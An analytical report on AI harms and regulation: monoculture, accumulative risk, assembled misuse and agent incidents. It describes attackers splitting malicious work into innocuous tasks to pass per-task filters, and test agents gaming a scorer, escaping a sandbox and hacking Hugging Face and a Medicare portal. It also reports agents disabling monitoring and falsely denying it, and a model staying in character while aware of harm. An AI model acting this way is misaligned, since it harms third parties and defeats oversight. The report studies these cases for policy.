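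Their model has two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice, and it inherits any mistake in the ranking. If the second firm uses its own recruiter instead, it gets an independent assessment of the candidates.

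An algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does best by adopting it, whatever the other does, yet both would make better hires on average if neither used it. This result holds under two conditions that common models of ranking satisfy. A test at either firm would correctly find the algorithm better than the recruiter. The problem disappears if the algorithm is good enough, because a nearly perfect ranking serves both firms well.

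Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) set a limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (The earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) They prove that for any number of firms and rankings, the best achievable total value of hires is at most twice what firms get when each pursues its own interest. They describe monoculture as "not that bad", although the worst case, losing half the value of all hires, is a large loss. The limit holds only if each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings are systematically biased, which is a common complaint about hiring software, the loss can be larger, and in the extreme it has no limit.

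Both papers are mathematical and contain no measurements. Kim and colleagues tested some of the predictions using real CVs and job descriptions but simulated firms. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

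Kim and colleagues then let firms fill their vacancies and applicants choose between offers, and this changed the results. As the theory predicts, firms sharing one model were less likely than other firms using AI to hire the best candidates. But applicants who found jobs got ones they ranked higher, because the favoured applicants received many offers and could choose among them. Monoculture in hiring is therefore not clearly bad for applicants as a group, even if it is very bad for those every firm rejects.

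In a market where several employers share a hiring algorithm, each employer could pass a careful audit. New York City already requires audits of hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that researchers have hardly examined the effects of sharing one.

### When the total is more than a sum

The arithmetic at the start of this section treats total harm as a sum, so twice as many uses produce twice as many cases. Some theorists argue that harms can also make one another worse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A decisive risk is the risk of one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk grows through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

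Her main example is set in 2040. Fake media, insecure household devices, surveillance and mass unemployment have already worn down trust and stability when an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The example is less gradual than her theory, because an attack on that scale would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A rule aimed at dangerous capabilities might cover the AI system that carried out the attack.

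Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects. She replies that the complexity is real and that simpler models miss it, and she proposes a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share data, as financial regulators do. She supports her argument with analogies to climate change and financial crises, and leaves the critical thresholds and the simulations that might test the idea to later work.

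*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could cause harm even if no single deployment fails. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. That reason weakens if AI does the work and the government taxes AI profits instead.

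Competition pushes each firm and state to replace people with AI, and people's loss of influence in one area spreads to others. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can spend their profits on lobbying just as workers lose the power to strike. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose all influence over society's institutions, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

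In this scenario the probability of failure, p, could be zero in every deployment. No test of a single system would find anything wrong, however strict the threshold, because the harm comes from millions of successful replacements. This is the hardest case for a deployment-based rule, and also the one with the least evidence. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US national income had stayed near 60% for over a century, so the decline they fear had not shown up in that figure. They suggest new measures, such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but these still need developing. Sharma and colleagues see a possible link between their findings and this scenario, but they measured possible effects on individuals in single conversations, not a permanent loss of human influence.

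In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both theories include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing are likely to organise, strike, vote for restrictions or stop using the products. He expects serious social conflict, which would change the course of events in ways neither theory describes.

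This is a good objection to treating either scenario as a forecast, but it does less to weaken the claim that the danger exists, because resistance can fail. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that competitive pressure could defeat their efforts. Neither side has data to settle how strong the resistance would be.

### Whether ordinary law already covers it

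Courts and regulators dealt with small, repeated harms long before AI, and a critic of new rules could say that product liability, consumer law and competition law are enough. If all 1,825 people harmed each year in the opening example won compensation, the developer would pay for the total harm without anyone having to count the cases, and would have good reason to prevent them. Legislators would not have to guess in advance which uses were dangerous.

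The argument holds when victims can be identified and can trace the cause. If an agent deletes a firm's customer records and the command is in the log, the firm knows what it lost and whom to sue. Some losses are too small to justify a lawsuit, as when a chatbot service overcharges a million people by one euro each. Consumer law can help in such cases because an authority can act for all the victims. Some legal systems also let victims combine their claims.

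Competition law is better suited to some group effects, because competition authorities examine whole markets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on what can go wrong when AI systems interact, divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Much of it concerns more advanced agents than those now in use, but one case study is about pricing algorithms at German petrol stations. A program that sets one station's prices may look harmless, but an authority that compares many stations can see prices rising together. Proving a violation may be harder, because cartel law generally requires an agreement or some contact between competitors, and programs that have each learned to keep prices high may have had neither.

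Liability works badly when the harm is visible only in statistics. Suppose 10,000 people a year in some country suffer a certain mental health crisis, and a chatbot raises the number to 10,500. The chatbot has harmed 500 people, but nobody can tell which ones. For any one of the 10,500, the chance that the chatbot caused the crisis is just under 5%. A court that asks whether the chatbot more likely than not caused the crisis will reject every claim, and the developer will pay nothing for the harm to those 500 people.

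Courts have sometimes relaxed this test, for example for workers whose successive employers had all exposed them to asbestos. Those courts knew that asbestos had caused the illness and were unsure only which employer was to blame. With the chatbot, it is unclear whether the product contributed to a particular person's crisis at all.

Other victims may not know that they have grounds for complaint. If 20 firms use the same model and reject the same applicant, the applicant sees 20 separate decisions, and each firm can defend its own. Discrimination law may help if the model disadvantages people of a particular sex or ethnic group, but not if it only gives low scores to people with unusual careers. Someone who hands personal decisions to a chatbot may be pleased with it and see no reason to complain.

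The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe offers even fewer grounds for a liability claim, since the products are not defective and their buyers are satisfied. Voters could still respond with taxes or limits on automation, but they would need to know how far the change had gone, and they would not learn that from individual lawsuits.

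## Harm assembled from ordinary tasks: what misuse reports show

A user can do serious harm with an AI system without asking it for anything alarming. For example, someone might ask an office agent to list the computers on a network, write a script that copies files, sort a folder of customer records and draft a firm letter about a payment. Administrators and office workers make requests like these every day, but if the network belongs to another company, the same four requests can amount to theft and blackmail. Unlike accumulated harm, which requires a great many uses, assembled harm requires only one user and a few tasks that fit together.

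A filter that checks each task separately can pass all of them. Call the tasks t₁ to tₙ, and suppose the filter blocks any task whose risk is at or above a threshold T. The whole set gets through if its riskiest task is below the threshold:

max r(tᵢ) < T.

This condition does not limit the combined risk of the tasks. Adding up their separate risks would not measure it either, because the tasks depend on one another. A thief can do little damage with a list of a company's computers until he has a way into them, and access is little use to him if he cannot find the valuable files.

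Looking at the tasks together can reveal much more than looking at each one alone. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is an attacker and that every attacker makes the same ten requests. An ordinary user has a one-in-three chance of making each request, independently of the others. One such request raises the probability that its sender is an attacker from 0.01% to 0.03%, which is far too low to justify blocking anyone. If the same person makes all ten, the probability rises to about 86%.

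Some honest users would also make all ten requests, because companies hire security testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. If 1 user in 1,000 is a tester who makes all ten, the probability that a user with this pattern is an attacker falls to about 9%. An AI company that blocked everyone with the pattern would block ten testers for every attacker. To tell them apart, it would need to know who owned the network and whether the owner had agreed to the test.

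People were combining others' ordinary work to cause harm long before AI. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a recent case in which Russian operatives set up a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America, who apparently did their research in good faith. Employees who become suspicious can ask colleagues or resign, but a model that starts each session afresh has much less information that could reveal a harmful purpose.

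### An extortion campaign and an espionage campaign

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, an AI agent Anthropic sells for writing and running software, to steal data from organisations and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says the thefts may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The ransom demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally higher.

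Much of the work would have looked normal in an IT or accounts department. Claude Code scanned networks, extracted and sorted records, and studied the victims' finances to work out how much each could pay. It also did tasks that were suspicious in themselves, such as disguising malicious programs as Microsoft tools and writing ransom notes that listed the stolen data and threatened to publish it. The harm therefore came only partly from tasks that looked ordinary, and a good filter that checked one task at a time could have stopped some of the work.

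Combining ordinary tasks mattered more in an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

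In one hacking campaign, human attackers chose the targets. Software they had built then divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as looking for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to separate instances of Claude. These jobs "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and the attackers disguised their overall purpose. Most of their tools were open-source programs that security testers also use. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second.

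Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. They had to check Claude's results carefully because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that did not work.

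Outside experts have disputed how autonomous the campaign was. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, calls it a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions. She thinks existing automation could have achieved similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, considers the individual attacks trivial but is alarmed that the AI largely coordinated them itself.

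Part of the disagreement is about which work to count. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, concedes that the operation was not fully automatic. People did the hardest part, which was building the software that coordinated Claude. The 80% to 90% figure leaves out this preparation because it covers only tactical work during the attacks. Klein estimates that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

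The same article quotes two critics of the evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces for others to check and that the techniques were all off the shelf. Klein replied that the company shares such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic could tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done just as well.

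Whether this was assembled harm depends little on how much of the coordination people did, because Claude still received tasks that looked ordinary. Beaumont's complaint about off-the-shelf techniques is consistent with that. Easterly's doubt is more serious, because if standard tools could have done the same work, Claude added little to the attack, and a rule that kept the group off Claude would have prevented little harm.

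### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Individual cases cannot show what most attackers do with AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers compared the users' activity with ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. All 13,873 actions they recorded fitted existing categories, and these actions covered 482 techniques.

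Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 560 accounts, or 67.3%, used Claude to develop malware or similar tools. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for "lateral movement", moving from one computer to another inside a breached network. A request for malware can be harmful by itself, so many of these accounts are probably not examples of harm assembled from ordinary tasks.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. If the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, chance would almost never produce such a large rise. The way accounts were selected might produce one, because the study included only those with enough detail to classify.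 Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also explain part of the increase.

GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign, received the maximum risk score of 100. It had used 30 catalogued techniques, compared with a median of 16. But dozens of medium-risk users had similar profiles, and several low-risk users had tried more than 30 techniques. Across all accounts, the number of techniques accounted for only about 7% of the variation in risk scores (a correlation of 0.27). Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because it had linked standard techniques into one operation, in which the model carried out a step, assessed the result and chose what to do next.

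MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* breaks the operation into familiar steps, such as scanning a network and collecting files. Its introduction explains that the operators divided the attacks into separate tasks, but ATT&CK has no category for combining such tasks. An analyst who had only the list of techniques would struggle to tell this campaign from a much less serious one.

The conclusion about linking rests mainly on one group and on a score that Anthropic designed. Since the score includes the model's contribution, a group that gave most of the work to Claude was likely to score highly. Individual techniques are still informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall, and no other technique predicted the score nearly as well. Guru and colleagues expect this signal to weaken as more attackers use AI inside networks they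 have breached.

People who used only the chatbot, only the coding tools or only a direct connection to the model had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, although about 80% of the users had misused Claude Code. This does not directly test the EU's approach, which looks at intended purpose rather than product, but it suggests that a regulator could not find the dangerous users by focusing on one kind of software.

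### Dating apps, purchasing and surveillance

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers hacking and other misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. It also accuses several Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities by sending it millions of queries. The company warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" because it chose the most notable and novel ones.

In one case, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas, although it advertised the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude ran more than 4,700 personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people and generated about 2.36 million messages. Once users reached a quota, they had to buy in-app coins to continue. The studio also hired real people for tasks the personas could not do, such as live video calls.

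Claude's task in each conversation was to play a character and write the next reply, as legitimate companion chatbots do. Anthropic said the deception and the charges were "not visible from inside any exchange". But in a few of the conversations the company sampled, including some in which users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and still stayed in character.

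Like other companion chatbots, these personas could have stayed outside the AI Act's high-risk category, but their provider would still have had to tell people they were dealing with a machine. The scheme depended on hiding this, which the duty would have prohibited no matter how each message looked. A dishonest studio might have ignored the duty, but an authority could have proved the breach more easily than fraud, because it would not have needed to show what any customer had lost.

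Another user, who claimed to be a procurement manager at a design bureau in Moscow, had Claude find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and write tender documents, which is routine work for a purchasing department. The goods included German-made magnetic sensors, several thousand solar wafers suitable for spacecraft, and oxygen equipment for aircrew, all of which have civilian and military uses. Anthropic concluded that the buyers were probably Russian government and defence customers, and that the user was arranging to get around European trade controls. Anthropic says such activity is hard to identify because the requests "seem individually mundane".

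In the third case, a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude as the main software engineer to build a much larger system, a surveillance platform called Lakana 360, for Mali's state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. Officials can enter a phone number and receive a dossier without showing a court order, even though Malian law requires one for some of the records.

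Writing a database query, building a search page and making a check optional are all ordinary programming tasks. In this case, one of the checks was a warrant requirement, which the consultant had removed from the part of the platform that writes the dossiers. A deployment-based rule could more easily cover the finished platform than the coding assistant, because the platform has an obvious purpose. But the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

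Anthropic found a similar gap in its own safeguards when it investigated two units linked to Iran's security forces. Claude refused their explicit requests to profile people but accepted many of their requests for surveillance software. Someone who wants to profile a dissident may get more help by asking for a general tool and entering the name later.

### Operations that use several models

An AI company may see only part of an operation even if it studies every request its customers make. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) explains that malicious users typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. They may also use different AI models for different parts of the work. The dating studio also used a smaller model from another developer to suggest replies for its human workers and a third model to edit profile pictures.

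OpenAI's main example is a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Later, the same user had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local computers.

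The refusal worked as OpenAI intended, but it did not stop the campaign. Editing a status report is a very ordinary use of a chatbot, and it probably contributed little to the harm. But OpenAI learned a great deal about the operation from it, and might have learned much less if the model had refused that task as well.

A romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia depended even more on routine work. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency, translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and analyse accounts. Their own messages suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. The company believes targeted advertising was a major reason people responded, so the AI-written text may not have been what made the scam work.

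Investigators may need to look well beyond an AI company's own records to find the rest of an operation. In the case described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), they began with AI-generated social media posts, which led them to a supposed expert institute. Its website contained copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached relatively few people.

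### Where the patterns became visible

In several of these cases, the user wrote something that gave the purpose away.

| Case | What the AI was used as | What revealed the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | Coding agent | The ransom notes |
| Espionage | Coding agent | Sustained activity over many sessions |
| Dating apps | Role-play chatbot | The profiles, charges and instructions taken together |
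| Military purchasing | Office assistant | Briefings that described how to avoid trade controls |
| Surveillance in Mali | Coding assistant | The design of the platform as a whole |
| Campaign against Japan's prime minister | Chatbot | A request to plan it |
| Romance scam | Chatbot | Daily reports on how much money to take from each victim |

A single request or document pointed to the misuse in four of the seven cases. Some of the Cambodian scammers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. A defender of task-by-task filters could reasonably argue that criminals are careless and that a filter needs to catch only one of their mistakes.

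Published cases probably make that argument look stronger than it is, because companies can report only the operations they detect, and careless users are easier to detect. Someone who never wrote down the purpose of the work would be less likely to appear in these reports. In the CyberScoop article, Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, finds it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could build its own. She suspects the group wanted to be noticed. If she is right, the best-known case of assembled harm is a poor guide to groups that want to stay hidden.

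The reports don't show how common such harm is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, which is few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The true number of malicious networks could be much higher. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have an interest in making their models look capable and their safety teams effective. Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. For example, the FBI issued a public warning about a fake law firm scam that OpenAI also describes.

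Each of these companies already looks beyond single tasks. OpenAI says it studies patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". Anthropic spotted a network of about 70 fake news sites after they published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another, and it traced them all to a single Claude account. Any one site would have looked like a local newspaper to a reader. But examining one account at a time can also miss misuse, because some attackers use many accounts and others use access keys stolen from legitimate customers, whose normal work then appears alongside the attack.

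A deployment-based rule could in principle do better than a filter for single tasks. The extortionist's use of Claude Code was one deployment with a criminal purpose, so its risk r(d) would have been far above any sensible threshold. The EU's test would miss it because that test relies on stated purpose, and Claude Code's stated purpose is software development. A test based on actual use could catch it, but would still have trouble with the dating apps, because the studio divided the work among several developers' models and no single developer had a record of the whole scheme.

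Any such rule would also have to put the duty on someone likely to comply. In the extortion and espionage cases, the deployer was the attacker. The AI companies were in a better position to act, and they banned the accounts under their own usage policies, which apply in every setting. The ban stopped the consultant in Mali from using Claude for further work on Lakana 360, but it did not shut down the platform, because the platform runs on local models.

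## Harm caused by agents during testing and routine work

An AI agent can do serious harm even when none of its users intend any. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had no malicious user to ban, and the test did not fall under any of the high-risk uses in the EU AI Act.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

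The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent proves that it has broken into its assigned target by retrieving a piece of data called a flag, and an automated scorer checks the result. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment designed to keep agents away from the internet and the company's other systems. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The two models that took part in the break-in were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The prototype was responsible for most of the activity.

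On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent coordinated others by sending them hundreds of assignments.

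The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and these agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into their targets. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. METR concluded that the attack grew out of this effort and that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. On either account the agents were cheating, and the attack was probably unnecessary because, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to get around.

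Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, obtained internal credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI reports that the activity did not affect its customers' data or its products.

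METR estimated its figures and inferred the motive from what the agents wrote as they worked. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the investigators relied heavily on other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that it removed nothing else important to the conclusions without an explicit note.

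### The Medicare portal and other cases

An OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website in June. It accessed public and non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Portal, which belongs to the country's public health insurance scheme (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September. At that stage, no personal information was thought to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

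The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) describes officials as furious about the delay. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident, apparently unaware that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian portal in June. OpenAI may not have caused the whole delay between the breach and the public announcement, because Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

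By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to a Fortune report that month. The total is probably higher. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two figures may be based on different definitions, and losing control of an agent does not necessarily harm anyone.

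Some of the incidents began during ordinary work unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training was filling in a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to get around the block on internet access and failed. Five days later, another agent was looking for a protein database file and used an access key that a Hugging Face user had left exposed online. These incidents resemble the hypothetical case of the office agent that broke into a supplier's server to get a file.

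OpenAI has also had trouble with agents that its staff were using rather than testing. In October, the company reported that such agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). ABC News reported that the agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so.

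### Which rules would have applied beforehand

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were not yet in force when these incidents happened, and some of the incidents fell outside the Act's geographic scope. The table therefore applies the duties as if they had been in force everywhere, and it leaves out the Act's exclusion for research and testing.

| Incident | What the agent was doing | Would the high-risk rules have applied? |
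|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hacking exercises in a test | No, because Annex III does not list such tests |
| OpenAI's research systems | A separate test run | No, for the same reason |
| Spreadsheet and protein file | Office and research tasks in training | No, unless the agent's stated purpose included a listed use |
| Medicare portal | Not publicly clear | Only if the agent's stated purpose happened to include a listed use |
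| Disabled monitoring | Routine work inside OpenAI | No, unless the agent's stated purpose included a listed use |

The agent in the Medicare case did not fall under Annex III's entry on public healthcare. That entry covers AI that decides who is eligible, and the Australian government had not deployed the agent for this or any other purpose. The case is the easiest to misjudge because the agent did its damage in a health portal, and public health insurance sounds like a high-risk setting. Its classification would have been the same if it had broken into a bank or a school.

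The Texas bill would not have covered these cases either, because none of the agents was making decisions about consumers. Legislators could add hacking tests to a list of high-risk uses. That would have covered the Hugging Face case but not the spreadsheet case, and nobody would put all spreadsheet work on such a list.

### The exclusion for research and testing

Article 2 of the AI Act would have limited what even a longer list could cover. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

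These exclusions make sense for a law based on purpose. An unfinished product has no customers and often no settled use, and requiring full paperwork for every experiment would lead laboratories to run fewer of them, including safety tests. OpenAI was running ExploitGym partly to decide which safeguards its models needed. But the exclusions also rest on the assumption that experiments stay in the laboratory, and this one reached Hugging Face.

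The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers testing only until a model goes on the market. Two weeks after the attack, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) called GPT-5.6 Sol OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling the model in the EU, the exclusion might no longer have covered further tests of it. The research prototype was never going to be released, so the exclusion could have covered it indefinitely. OpenAI might also have invoked Article 2(6), but a prototype that helps a company develop its next commercial model is hard to describe as solely scientific.

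A company that relied on an agent for its own work in a European office could not easily call the agent an experiment, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU. The Act would then apply, but its high-risk duties would not unless the agent's purpose was on the high-risk list.

Article 2(8) also does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies. That definition fits a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool, much better than it fits the agents' escape at OpenAI, although one could argue that the OpenAI test became a real-world test once the agents reached the internet.

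Research that falls under Article 2(8) must still comply with other EU law, including data protection law. The Act's rules for the most capable models require providers to address systemic risks that arise during development, and the EU's Code of Practice sets out duties that apply before release. It is less clear how far these rules apply to a prototype that never goes on sale.

### How the authorities responded

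The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over the most capable models on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. Stan reports that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover. The unit responsible had 36 staff.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The first question suggests that the Commission still had no complete record of the incidents four months after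 the one at Hugging Face. In an open letter, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and sent OpenAI a subpoena at the end of September, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November under older state laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and that the company misled the public about its safeguards.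 Bonta wants a court to order changes, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI's own report contains some of the best evidence that the harm was foreseeable. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an internal service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next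 day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible did not grasp the significance of the communication between agents, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

The parties disagree about how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI found out only after Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's report, its own tools raised an alert on 19 July, and the two companies were in contact the next day and matched their evidence. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On both accounts, OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also stresses.

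Foreseeability alone will not win the case. Under California law, a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and OpenAI could argue that the agents broke into a few companies' computers, not the public's. Against this, the complaint alleges that any product or service that depends on a computer system or internet connection could be at risk next time. No court has yet decided whether that risk is enough to establish a public nuisance.

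### Liability and advance classification

When legislators list an activity as high-risk, they can impose duties on companies before anything goes wrong. A regulator can then punish a company for skipping a required test even if nobody is hurt, but only if the activity is on the list. A company can be held liable even for an unlisted activity. Bonta does not have to show that a hacking test is a high-risk use of AI, only that OpenAI's conduct broke laws that apply to any business.

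The weakness of liability is that it gives companies a reason to take care only to the extent that they expect to pay. Let p be the yearly chance of a break-in, H the harm to others, and q the chance that the victim traces the harm and makes the company pay for it. The company's expected bill is

p × q × H,

while the expected harm is p × H. Suppose p is 10% and H is $50 million, so that the expected harm is $5 million a year. A better sandbox that prevented the break-in for $2 million a year would be well worth having. But if victims recover their losses in only one case out of four, the expected bill is $1.25 million, and the company saves money by doing without the sandbox.

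Courts can correct for this by adding penalties, but only in cases that come to light, and the Australian government did not know for months that it had a case. Liability worked better for Hugging Face, which detected the attack on its own and kept enough evidence to identify the source. The company knew exactly what had happened to it, unlike the victims of a harm that shows up only in statistics.

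Criminal law is a less obvious fit. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, examines how Australia's criminal and privacy laws may apply when AI accesses data without permission. Hacking offences usually require that a person meant to gain access or knew it was unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant the agents to enter Hugging Face or the Medicare portal.

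Bonta is suing partly to prevent future harm, by having a court change how OpenAI operates. If he wins, OpenAI could have duties to act before harm occurs, much like those a regulator would impose. But those duties would bind only OpenAI, and they would take effect after at least two break-ins had already happened.

### Whether ordinary security duties would be enough

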